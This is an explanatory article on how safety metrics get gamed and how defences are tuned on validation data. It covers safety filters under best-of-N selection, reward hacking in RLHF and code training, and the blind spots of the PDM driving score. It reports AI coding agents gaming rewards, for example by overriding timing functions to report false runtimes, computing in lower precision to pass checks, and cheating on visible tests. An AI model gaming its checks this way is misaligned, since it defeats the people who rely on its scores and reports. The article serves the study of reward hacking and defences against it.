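# Defences against gaming a safety metric, and how they are tuned on validation data

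## Safety metrics, thresholds and validation data

A safety metric is a measurable score or verdict that stands in for the safety of an AI system. Developers use one because they cannot observe safety directly at scale, since no team can read every answer a chatbot gives. The metric may be a filter's score, a driving score, or a second model's verdict on the first one's work. A system can do well on any of these without being safe. Metric gaming occurs when a system improves or passes its metric without a matching improvement in what the metric stands for. It is usually called reward hacking when the metric is also the reward in training.

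*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, groups safety metrics with benchmark scores and training rewards because all of them can improve while the property they are meant to track stays uncertain. Defences include rules that reject outputs beyond a set limit, caps on how much a score can count, limits on how hard a system may optimise, and monitoring for gaming. Each has settings, which designers usually choose using data held out of training.

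### A filter and its two kinds of error

A chatbot can draft several answers to each question and show the user only one. A safety filter, which is a trained model, gives every draft a score between 0 and 1, where higher means safer, and the system discards drafts that score below a fixed threshold. Another model scores the remaining drafts by how good it predicts people will find them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Drawing N candidates and returning the one with the highest score is known as best-of-N. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies best-of-N with a safety filter applied before the ranking.

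The filter's score is the safety metric here, and the fixed number is the threshold. A rule of this type, which accepts or rejects according to whether a measured quantity lies within a set limit, is a boundary check. What the designers actually care about is the true safety criterion, whether the answer is in fact safe to give, and the filter only estimates that. It can therefore err in two directions. A false acceptance is an unsafe answer that the filter lets through, and a false alarm is a safe answer that it rejects. With invented counts for 1,000 drafts:

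| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 855 | 45 (false alarms) | 900 |
| Unsafe answer | 10 (false acceptances) | 90 | 100 |

This filter classifies 945 of the 1,000 drafts correctly. Its recall, the share of unsafe answers that it flags, is 90%. Choosing a threshold always means weighing false acceptances against false alarms. A stricter threshold might cut false acceptances from 10 to 4 but raise false alarms from 45 to 150. A filter that rejects everything makes no false acceptances, but it is useless because it also rejects every safe answer.

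The meaning of "false positive" varies between papers. Wachi and colleagues use it for an unsafe answer that gets through their filter, because a positive verdict from the filter means "safe". For a monitor whose positive verdict means "gaming", it means the opposite error, an honest output that the monitor flags. Calling the first error a "false acceptance" and the second a "false alarm" avoids the confusion.

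Even if only ten of 865 accepted drafts are unsafe, the ranking model may select one of them, because it chooses a single draft from the 865 and can score unsafe drafts highly. Wachi and colleagues call it safety hacking when the selected answer passes the learned filter but violates the true safety criterion. This risk can grow with the number of drafts.

Using the table also requires knowing which answers are unsafe. Experiments have to approximate this with human labels, a stronger classifier or tasks with a known answer. Wachi and colleagues filtered answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, at a threshold of 0.95. Their working criterion was the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, though they did not treat it as ground truth. Strictly speaking, a false acceptance in such an experiment is a disagreement between two classifiers, and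 the measured rate is only as reliable as the second classifier.

### Three routes to a gamed metric

Gaming of a metric is most familiar from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn more predicted reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the reward model as a surrogate objective, and note that a language model trained on it may exploit its weaknesses without getting any better. Rewards that come from running code can be exploited too. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack found while OpenAI's GPT-5 was learning to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. In one, the code called the existing routine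 it was supposed to replace, and in another it ran a new kernel but ignored the result.

*hacktrace* (2026), a study of cheating in code generation, trained the language model Qwen3-14B with a plain reward for passing the visible tests. By the end of training, the model cheated in 95.9% of its passing answers. The experiment used a prompt under which models do learn to cheat, so the figure shows how common cheating can become but doesn't measure how often ordinary training leads to it.

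A system can also game its metric without any training if a later step searches its outputs for high scores. The chatbot above is one example. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives another, in robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. At each decision, the system drew up to 75 candidate actions, and a verifier predicted which were safe and how far each would advance the task. One selection rule kept only the candidates predicted to be safe and took the one with the best task score. It still picked more unsafe actions as the number of candidates grew. The verifier had wrongly predicted all of these to be safe, so no rule based on its predictions could have removed them. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score is running the same kind of search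 over ten candidates.

The remaining way to game a metric is to tamper with the scorer, which is possible only for systems that have access to it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when its environment is free of messes and disables its own vision so that it finds none. Coding agents now do similar things. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) measures the speed of kernels that AI agents write, and in 134 submissions (3.3%), the code overrode the timing functions so that they reported falsely short runtimes. The benchmark's checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for exploits of all kinds. The most common exploit, found in 259 kernels, was to compute in lower numerical precision than the task required and convert the result back to pass validation.

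There is no sharp line between tampering with a scorer and finding its blind spots. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of reward hacking because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering too. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Locking a timer stops an agent from rewriting it, but fixing a metric that measures the wrong thing requires making the metric more accurate.

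None of these routes requires intent. Skalse and colleagues use "optimisation" to mean any search process that tends to move towards higher scores. One of their examples is an electronic circuit, produced by artificial evolution, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a case where intent is harder to rule out. A kernel that reserves memory without clearing it may receive the correct output left there by the reference program, and can then pass the numerical check with values it never computed. The score would be the same whether this was a deliberate trick or an ordinary programming mistake.

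Some audits are designed to single out deliberate attempts. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands themselves show its purpose, such as when it edits the program that collects the results. The agent's stated reasoning can support a count but is never required, because models differ widely in how much of it they reveal. This rule is sensible for deciding what to hold against a model on a leaderboard, but it is too narrow for a defence, which must also stop accidental gaming.

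### Goodhart's law and the hackable proxy

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart and is commonly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind it. In the regressional kind, the score contains noise, so the highest-scoring candidate owes part of its score to luck. In the extremal kind, optimisation reaches a range where the score no longer tracks the goal. In the causal kind, an intervention changes the score without changing the goal. In the adversarial kind, another party exploits the measure for its own ends. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that symptoms alone do not identify the mechanism, which matters because correcting for noise will not stop an adversary.

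Skalse and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. A policy is a system's way of behaving. T is the true reward a policy earns on average, and P is the reward it earns by the proxy, the stand-in measure. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies a and b such that P(a) < P(b) while T(a) > T(b), so that switching from a to b raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms has a higher proxy score but a lower true value than another set. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but has a lower true value (1 against 2).

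Even the safe-looking proxy fails once the robot may act at random. Cleaning the attic for certain has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the bedroom nine times out of ten has a proxy value of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies that may randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. When the set of policies is finite, other unhackable pairs always exist.

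By this standard practically every useful metric is hackable, so the definition is of limited use to a designer. It requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, even if training or search would never find it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, considered it too restrictive and started from the way people choose proxies in practice. They require only that the proxy and the true reward correlate over the behaviour of some base policy. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes so long as cars drive roughly as people drive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopted this less strict definition for its guarantees. The definition also fits the chatbot's filter better, because a filter whose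 scores correlate with safety on ordinary answers may not do so on the unusual answers that a search for high scores finds.

Early measurements on language models support this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a larger model to stand in for the true reward. They found that as training or best-of-N selection raised a learned reward model's score, the true reward first rose and then fell.

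### Hyperparameters and the three-way split

A hyperparameter is a setting that the designer chooses rather than one learned in training. Examples are the filter's threshold, the number of drafts N, and the coefficient τ in the standard objective for training on human feedback. Liu and colleagues write this objective as the expected reward minus τ times a divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of a reference model. The model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors if τ is small, but hardly changes if τ is very large.

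The setting chosen for a defence can determine whether gaming appears at all. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) varied a coefficient that controls how strongly the reward model compresses its input. An indicator of reward hacking rose sharply late in training when the coefficient was below 0.1, and the hacking disappeared at 0.1 or above. The indicator is also a metric, so the choice of coefficient is only as reliable as the indicator.

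Researchers divide their data into three parts to avoid misjudging the settings they choose. They fit the model's parameters on the training data and compare candidate hyperparameters on the validation data, which they keep out of training. They use the test data only when the choices are final, to estimate how well the chosen system works. If a designer tries fifty thresholds and keeps the one with the best validation result, some of that result is luck, and the designer needs the test data to estimate how much.

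Wachi and colleagues removed duplicates from three collections of harmful requests and split the remaining 893 prompts into 179 for validation and 714 for testing. A prompt in both sets would let the test repeat what the designer had already seen. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. In *PersonalPlan*, Wen, Cao and colleagues (2026) worked with teaching plans in which several learners could share one programming question, so they split the data by question and kept all the learners for a question in the same set. Their test set held 305 plans from 173 questions, none of which appeared in the model's training data.

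The names "validation set" and "test set" are not always reliable. Gao and colleagues, for example, reserved a tenth of their comparisons as a "held out test set" and used it to compute what they called a validation loss. Whatever a dataset is called, it becomes validation data once someone uses it to make a choice.

### "Anti-hacking" as a label

Papers use the terms "anti-hacking" and "anti-reward-hacking" for quite different things. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, they cover inspecting the code, isolating the program while it runs, and using prompts that discourage cheating. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Huawei's Ascend processors, includes anti-reward-hacking in its specification, with checks that the measured work comes from the submitted kernel. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), the "Anti-Reward-Hacking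 Policy" is a text file in the agent's workspace that forbids actions such as editing tests. The "anti-hacking safeguards" of Wen and colleagues are six rules for language-model judges. One rule is to run every comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree.

Here, an anti-hacking defence is a mechanism that blocks metric gaming, removes its benefit or detects it, and that works whether or not the system cooperates. Code inspection and isolation meet this definition. Written policies and prompts may be useful, but they do not meet it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* makes the same distinction, using prompts to guide the agent and runtime checks for enforcement.

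## How a score can rise while behaviour gets worse

Driving software has to be safe, make progress and keep its passengers comfortable. Researchers often measure all three with one number, commonly the PDM score (PDMS). Its formula is short enough that a reader can work out by hand which kinds of bad driving leave the score unchanged.

### The PDM score

The score comes from *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark of the same name for planners, the part of driving software that decides where the car should go. The planner receives sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and returns a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the car along that path, while other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The benchmark computes five subscores from the resulting motion and combines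 them:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

| Part | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC (no at-fault collision) | Whether the car causes a collision | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC (drivable area compliance) | Whether the car stays on the drivable surface | 0 or 1 |
| EP (ego progress) | Distance along the route, as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could safely cover | 0 to 1 |
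| TTC (time to collision) | Whether the car always keeps a minimum time from a collision, assuming constant speed and heading | 0 or 1 |
| C (comfort) | Whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits | 0 or 1 |

NC and DAC are boundary checks that act as gates, meaning that they multiply the rest of the score.

Suppose a plan hits nothing, stays on the road, passes the TTC and comfort checks and covers 80% of the reference distance. Its score is 1 × 1 × (5·0.8 + 5·1 + 2·1)/12 = 11/12, or 0.917. The same plan would score 0.5 if it failed the TTC check and 0 if it left the drivable area. A car that stands still where the reference planner found a way forward has an EP of 0, but it still scores 7/12, or 0.583, if it passes everything else.

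The benchmark scores each scene separately and then averages over the 12,146 scenes in its standard test set (it has no standard validation set, as *S2Planner* (2026) points out). *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) warns that multiplying the averaged subscores does not give the averaged score. For TransFuser, one of the original baseline planners, the published average subscores multiply to 0.801, but its PDMS is 0.840. This is partly because a plan that leaves the road also gets no credit for progress, so multiplying the averages counts the same failure twice.

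Human drivers score 0.948 on these scenes and lose points almost only on progress. Planners have nearly closed the gap since 2024, in many cases because developers now train on the score or select plans by it. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) computed the PDMS of every path in a fixed set and trained a planner to prefer paths that were high-scoring and close to the human one. The planner in *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates 64 candidate paths and picks the one with the highest predicted PDMS, which raised its score to 0.945.

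There is evidence that PDMS tracks good driving among existing planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with results from closed-loop simulation, in which the software keeps replanning from wherever its own driving has taken it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, though over only eight planners. As with the correlated proxies described earlier, this agreement may not last once planners optimise the score.

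Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, tested whether it does. They began by looking for places where the score stops responding to behaviour. If D is a measured behaviour, c = h(D) is the subscore computed from it and S is the total score, the chain rule gives

∂S/∂D = (∂S/∂c) × h′(D)

The first factor is the subscore's weight in the total. For progress, with both gates at 1, ∂PDMS/∂EP = 5/12, so ten more percentage points of progress add about 0.042. This weight is zero for a behaviour the formula leaves out (omission). The second factor, h′(D), is zero wherever the subscore is flat (thresholding). The score can also fail to respond because the controller changes the motion before the benchmark measures it (execution).

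### Omission: driving on the wrong side

The benchmark computes a subscore for driving against the traffic, called driving direction compliance (DDC), but gives it zero weight in PDMS, so a lower DDC does not itself reduce PDMS. DDC is 1 if the car covers less than 2 m against the traffic in every one-second window, 0.5 if the largest distance in any window is between 2 and 6 m, and 0 if it is more than 6 m.

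To confirm this, Zhu and colleagues built pairs of plans for the same scene. One plan followed the centre of the route, and the other ran parallel to it at the same speeds, offset 1.75 or 3.5 m to one side. They kept the 42 pairs, from 37 scenes, in which both plans passed the collision and road checks, had the same TTC and comfort subscores, and made almost equal progress. The offset plans travelled an average of 8.80 m against the traffic, according to the map, but the mean difference in PDMS was 0.000019. If DDC had been a gate like NC and DAC, the offset plans would have scored 0.797 lower on average.

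The researchers designed these pairs to expose the gap, so the pairs don't show that training exploits it. Evidence on this comes from ReCogDrive, a planner trained first to imitate human driving and then by reinforcement learning with PDMS as its reward. The PDMS of its smaller version, ReCogDrive-2B, rose from 0.863 to 0.905 after reinforcement learning. Its DDC fell from 0.980 to 0.967, and its lane keeping, which PDMS also leaves out, fell from 0.860 to 0.802, which means about 700 more failures among the 12,146 scenes. A plan fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of the lane for two seconds outside junctions. The fall in DDC is much smaller, equivalent to about 160 scenes going from full compliance to none. The larger version, ReCogDrive-8B, changed in the same directions by smaller amounts.

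Search at test time can also raise a score while behaviour gets worse. TOAD takes a finished planner and searches for plans with a higher predicted PDMS. On a set of difficult scenes, one round of search raised the true PDMS of the top-ranked plan by 0.008, but lowered its DDC from 0.94 to 0.91. The plans TOAD uses in the end kept a DDC above 0.91 because its full procedure penalises discomfort and departures from the original plan.

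### Thresholding: anything within the limit

Comfort and TTC are pass-or-fail checks. For a quantity d with an upper limit b, the subscore h(d) is 1 when d < b and 0 otherwise, so h′(d) = 0 at every value below the limit. Gentle braking therefore earns the same comfort subscore as braking just inside the limit.

In NAVSIM the comfort limits are so generous that almost every plan passes. Zhu and colleagues counted 410 failures in 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14%. One of the six conditions in the check limits lateral acceleration, which is always zero in the simplified car model, so that condition cannot fail. The comfort term therefore adds a constant 2/12 to the score of nearly every plan that passes the gates.

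This produces many ties. The planner DiffusionDrive v2 proposes 800 candidate paths per scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, multiple candidates tied for the highest PDMS, with about 147 tied on average. Within these tied groups, heading jitter, a measure of how unevenly a path changes direction, ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians. Selecting by PDMS alone does not favour the smoother paths.

Behaviour can also get worse during training without crossing the threshold for a pass. Plan-R1, a planner tested on the older nuPlan benchmark, improved its closed-loop score from 0.855 to 0.889 after reinforcement learning. Its average peak forward jerk rose from 0.765 to 0.901 m/s³, but its comfort pass rate showed no clear change. The increase in jerk is statistically solid but probably matters little to a passenger, since NAVSIM's limit for the same quantity is 4.13 m/s³. The planner also kept to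 the road and the speed limit more often after training.

Replacing pass-or-fail comfort with a continuous score has a limited effect. Zhu and colleagues tried three continuous versions on plans they had already collected. DiffusionDrive v2 kept its lead over its smoother predecessor under all three, although the strictest version cut the lead to 65% of its original size on the difficult scenes. The effect is limited partly because the score still applies to the motion the controller produces, not the plan.

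### Execution: the controller smooths the plan

A car cannot follow every sudden change in a planned path, and the controller evens many of them out. Let T(u) be the motion that results from plan u, and s the score of that motion. If someone edits the plan by an amount v, the score changes by

s(T(u + v)) − s(T(u))

For a small edit, this is approximately s′(T(u)) × T′(u) × v. The product is close to zero when the controller smooths the edit away, because T′(u) is then close to zero in the direction of v. Zhu and colleagues used the difference instead of the derivative because the edits they tested were large.

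The controller absorbed most of the extra peak acceleration that reinforcement learning added to ReCogDrive-2B's plans. The average peak in the plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the peak in the simulated car's motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². Zhu and colleagues then smoothed the positions in DiffusionDrive v2's plans. This removed 70% of the plans' heading jitter on the difficult scenes and changed PDMS by −0.003, indistinguishable from zero. With Qwen-Drive, another planner trained by reinforcement learning, they evened out the speeds along each path. The largest planned rate of speed change fell from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s², and PDMS changed by −0.0002. In one scene that they chose as an illustration, a visibly oscillating plan scored 0.979, while the human driver's path scored 0.878.

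This insensitivity is not always a fault. If the real car has a similar controller, its passengers will feel the smoothed motion, so the score should measure that motion. Zhu and colleagues accept this. A rough plan becomes a problem when a different controller has to follow it, or when the planner keeps replanning from the results of its own earlier plans.

### Gains that reverse in closed loop

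Zhu and colleagues tested both conditions in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. They ran five pairs of planners on 288 scenes taken from cases in which another planner had failed. Each planner made a new plan every half second for four seconds. In one condition, NAVSIM's controller followed the plans. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly along each planned path. The scenes, traffic and scoring rules were the same in both.

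The table gives the average PDMS before and after optimisation, which means reinforcement learning for the first four planners and test-time search for TOAD.

| Planner | With NAVSIM's controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
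| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

For three of the five models, training raised the score under one way of executing plans but lowered it under the other. Qwen-Drive's reversal involved a serious failure, leaving the road. After reinforcement learning, the number of scenes in which this happened rose from 26 to 111 under playback but fell from 66 to 27 with the controller.

The damage seems to build up through replanning. Smoothing a single plan does not explain it, because freezing Qwen-Drive's first plan and switching only the way of executing it changed the trained planner's score by just 0.005. In 83% of the trained planner's plans from an earlier set of playback runs, the predicted speed fell between half a second and one second ahead, but the next plan usually replaced that prediction with a higher speed. All seven of these revisions were upward in 196 of 287 scenes, compared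 with one scene for the version trained only by imitation. In one case, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

Playback is unrealistic, because no real car follows a path perfectly. With the controller, the trained planners did drive better on these scenes, and ReCogDrive-2B's DDC rose from 0.93 to 0.99. Zhu and colleagues also did not establish that training had favoured the motions that the controller removes. The scenes were short, unusually difficult and limited to recorded traffic. Even so, the reversals are large, and a developer who tested only with NAVSIM's controller would not have seen them.

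### NoRD: a planner that mostly improved

NoRD was also trained with PDMS as its reward, and its results show that a blind spot does not have to lead to worse behaviour. Its score rose from 0.738 to 0.846, DDC from 0.946 to 0.963, and lane keeping from 0.813 to 0.827. Heading jitter fell from 0.99 to 0.78 radians, and the distance between the planned and driven paths did not clearly change. NoRD was one of the two planners that gained under both the controller and playback.

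Zhu and colleagues offer two possible reasons. NoRD started from a much lower score, so it had more room for changes that improve everything at once. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, which may keep it from choosing strange but high-scoring ones. They did not test either explanation, which would require training the same planner with and without the fixed set.

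Even in this favourable case, one of the subscores is misleading. NoRD's average EP rose by 0.091, which suggests that it learned to cover more ground, but its planned paths actually became slower and 0.66 m shorter. The reason is that a plan earns progress only if it passes both gates:

average EP = (share of plans that pass) × (average EP among those that pass)

The share of plans that passed rose from 81.7% to 92.3%, while average progress among the passing plans barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.847. NoRD stayed on the road and avoided collisions more often, which improved safety but not progress.

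### The extended score and its waiver

The second version of the benchmark fills the gap in direction. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, score plans with the extended PDM score:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

TLC is compliance with traffic lights and LK is lane keeping. HC applies the comfort check to the car's recorded past and planned future together, and EC checks that consecutive plans agree in their motion. Driving direction compliance (DDC) now multiplies the rest of the score, so ∂EPDMS/∂DDC equals the product of all the other factors and is zero only when another factor is already zero. Of the 42 wrong-way plans, 31 had a DDC of 0, so their entire score would be 0.

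A strict gate can punish sensible driving, though. A car may have to enter the opposite lane briefly to get past an obstacle, and an error in the map can make a correct path look like a violation. Cao and colleagues therefore waive a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. In the notation of *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), where m is a subscore:

filter(agent, human) = 1 if m(human) = 0, and m(agent) otherwise

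According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), this applies to every subscore except EC, and only in the original recorded scenes. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from before a correction to the official filter as EPDMS*, so readers comparing published results need to check which version each paper used.

The waiver creates its own, smaller omission. If the human driver's DDC is 0, every planner receives full marks for direction in that scene, even one that stays in the opposite lane much longer than the human did. The other gates still apply, so that planner would still have to avoid a collision. A milder human violation, with a DDC of 0.5, does not trigger the waiver.

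When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with EPDMS, which includes the missing terms, ReCogDrive-2B's gain from optimisation shrank from 0.042 to 0.019. It stayed positive even though direction, lane keeping and HC had all worsened, because improvements on other terms outweighed those declines. A gate prevents such trade-offs within a single scene, but not across the thousands of scenes in an average.

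The full EPDMS test is harder. It scores the planner on the original scene, then has it plan again from artificial views of nearby positions the car might have reached, and multiplies the two results. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B went from 0.278 to 0.270 and Qwen-Drive from 0.303 to 0.306, neither a clear change, while NoRD rose from 0.178 to 0.257. ReCogDrive-2B's plans also became much less consistent with each other, as its EC on the artificial views fell from 0.688 to 0.310. Some of the lost advantage may come from the images, because this test also replaced the recorded camera images of the original scenes with rendered ones.

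Cao and colleagues found that their two-stage method explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop results between 83 planners, compared with 70% for a single stage. They had to leave out TLC, LK and EC because the closed-loop simulator did not support them, so the comparison supports the two-stage design more than it supports those three additions.

### Raising a score by stalling

A simulated driver can also improve a score by hardly driving. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, built simulated drivers for testing self-driving software. An engineer can steer them towards a higher score for safety, map compliance, speed or acceleration. Each score is a sum of penalties with the sign reversed, and the speed score penalises fast movement and fast turning. A simulated driver can therefore raise its speed score by driving a little more calmly or by stopping.

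An early version, after 40,000 training steps, raised its speed score by 51.3 points. The final version, after 200,000 steps, managed only 8.15. Judged by this number, the early version was six times as responsive to steering. Lu and colleagues then looked at how the drivers were moving:

| Under speed steering | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in speed score | 51.3 | 8.15 |
| Share of drivers stalled | 75.9% | 65.1% |
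| Average speed, relative to real drivers | 61% | 94.7% |
| Share of drivers off the road | 34.6% | 32.5% |

A driver counted as stalled if it moved less than 0.1 m per time step, or about 1 m/s. Steering added only 2.1 percentage points to the final version's stalled share, so although the share was high for both versions, it means little without the figure for unsteered drivers. Average speed differed much more clearly between the two versions, while the off-road rate was nearly the same.

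The same checks help distinguish careful driving from driving that is merely slow. When Lu and colleagues steered the final version towards safety, its safety score rose, while the stalled share went up by only 0.9 percentage points and the drivers kept 97.9% of real speed. The improvement therefore cannot have come mainly from stopping, and the researchers attribute it to defensive behaviour such as leaving more space. The checks also showed when steering became excessive. At five times the strength, the speed score rose further, to 14.1 points, but retained speed fell to 89.1%, and the researchers kept the lower setting for their main results.

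Without such measurements, it is easy to blame caution for a poor result. Wang and colleagues noticed that SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision and road subscores of the eight they compared, ranked third by PDMS but fifth in closed-loop driving. They concluded that it drove too cautiously and lost points for being slow. Their own data make this doubtful. SafeDrive's EP was 84.3%, higher than that of two planners that beat it in closed loop (81.8% and 82.3%). The closed-loop protocol also reports slow driving separately and does not deduct points for it from the main score. SafeDrive may still have been too cautious in closed loop, but showing that would require a record of its speeds there.

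## How search amplifies the errors of a safety filter

Anyone can identify the PDM score's blind spots from its formula, but a learned safety filter has no such formula, and its errors are among answers that nobody has labelled. The chatbot described earlier relies on such a filter before it returns the highest-ranked of its N drafts. Wachi and colleagues worked out how often this procedure leads to safety hacking and how the rate depends on N.

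### Contamination and amplification

For a single prompt, let g(y) be the filter's score for an answer y, and let b be the threshold. The accepted set contains every answer with g(y) ≥ b. Wachi and colleagues divide this set into A, the answers that are truly safe, and B, the unsafe answers, which are false acceptances. Safety hacking occurs when the system returns an answer from B. If the filter rejects every draft, the system returns nothing, which does not count as safety hacking.

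Contamination is B's share of the answers the filter accepts. In the invented counts given earlier, that share was 10 in 865, or 1.2%. A system that picked an accepted draft at random would return an unsafe answer 1.2% of the time, however many drafts it made. Amplification is how much ranking increases the chance of returning an answer from B. If unsafe answers tend to get the highest scores, picking the top draft returns them more than 1.2% of the time, and the excess can grow with N. If safe answers get the highest scores, ranking makes the system safer than a random pick.

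Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found the same division for correct and incorrect answers. If an accepted candidate is picked at random, the success rate approaches the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If the top-scoring candidate is picked, the success rate approaches the share that are correct at the very top of the score range. Either share may be larger. The overall rate of false acceptances can therefore be a poor guide to what users of a safety filter see, because they see only the highest-scoring answers.

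### Bounds for N drafts

Let p_A(t) be the probability that a single draft belongs to A and gets a ranking score above t, and let p_B(t) be the same probability for B. Each depends both on how often the model writes such answers and on how high they score. For every t,

P(unsafe choice) ≥ (1 − p_A(t))^N − (1 − p_A(t) − p_B(t))^N

The right-hand side is the probability that no safe accepted draft scores above t but at least one unsafe accepted draft does. Whenever that happens, the top draft is unsafe. The upper bound comes from the opposite event. If some safe accepted draft scores above a level s and no unsafe one does, the system cannot return an unsafe answer, so for every s,

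P(unsafe choice) ≤ 1 − (1 − p_B(s))^N + (1 − p_A(s) − p_B(s))^N

Suppose no safe draft that passes the filter scores above t, while 1% of all drafts are unsafe, pass the filter and score above t. The chance that the search returns an unsafe answer is then at least 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for 100 drafts and 99% for 500.

The overlap between safe and unsafe scores is usually less clear-cut, and a rougher version of the bound is easier to use. N·p_A(t) is the expected number of safe accepted drafts that score above t, and N·p_B(t) is the expected number of unsafe ones. If N·p_A(t) is at most 0.1 and N·p_B(t) is at least 3, the chance of an unsafe choice is at least 0.9 × (1 − e⁻³), or 86%. With enough labelled answers, a developer could estimate both numbers and see which grows faster with N.

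Wachi and colleagues also proved when an unsafe choice becomes certain in the limit. It does if some sequence of levels t_N satisfies

N·p_A(t_N) → 0 and N·p_B(t_N) → ∞

When unsafe accepted answers have a heavier upper tail than safe ones, extremely high scores are relatively more common among them. As the number of drafts N grows, the score threshold can then be raised so that the number of safe drafts above it falls towards zero while the number of unsafe drafts above it keeps growing.

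Suppose ranking errors are normally distributed, with standard deviation σ_A for safe accepted answers and a larger σ_B for unsafe ones, and the true quality of accepted answers varies only within a fixed range. The probability that an error with standard deviation σ exceeds c√(log N) is roughly N^(−c²/2σ²), so about N^(1 − c²/2σ²) of N drafts have an error that large. As N grows, this number shrinks if c is greater than σ√2 and grows if c is smaller, so any c between σ_A√2 and σ_B√2 meets the condition. The size of B only multiplies the count by a constant, so making false acceptances rarer delays the effect but does not prevent it.

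The result applies to each prompt separately. If the condition holds for 5% of the prompts that users send, the overall rate of unsafe choices will eventually be at least about 5%, even if ranking does no harm on the others.

### Small average errors

A corollary shows that low average error gives no protection against this. It uses a prompt with only two possible answers. The filter's threshold is 0.95 here, and the gap of 0.1 between the ranking scores is an arbitrary choice:

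| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per draft | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| True safety | 1 | 0 |
| Filter's score | 1 | 0.95 |
| True reward | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking score | 0 | 0.1 |

Both answers pass the filter, and the unsafe one ranks higher. Both models still have a small average error because the unsafe answer makes up only 0.1% of drafts. The root-mean-square error is 0.95 × √0.001 = 0.030 for the filter and 0.1 × √0.001 = 0.003 for the ranking model. But the system returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears among the N drafts, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N. This probability is 0.1% for one draft, 23% for 256 and 95% for about 3,000.

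If each draft has probability ε of being the unsafe answer, then (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) drafts are enough to make the probability of an unsafe choice at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is 2,996 drafts. If the filter made a tenth as many false acceptances, it would take ten times as many drafts to reach the same probability.

The example is a worst case, because the unsafe answer always beats the safe ones, and it doesn't show how often real models behave this way. It does rule out any guarantee based only on average errors. A developer could also easily miss the problem, because a sample of 1,000 drafts has a 37% chance of containing no unsafe answers.

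### A toy problem with erratic scores

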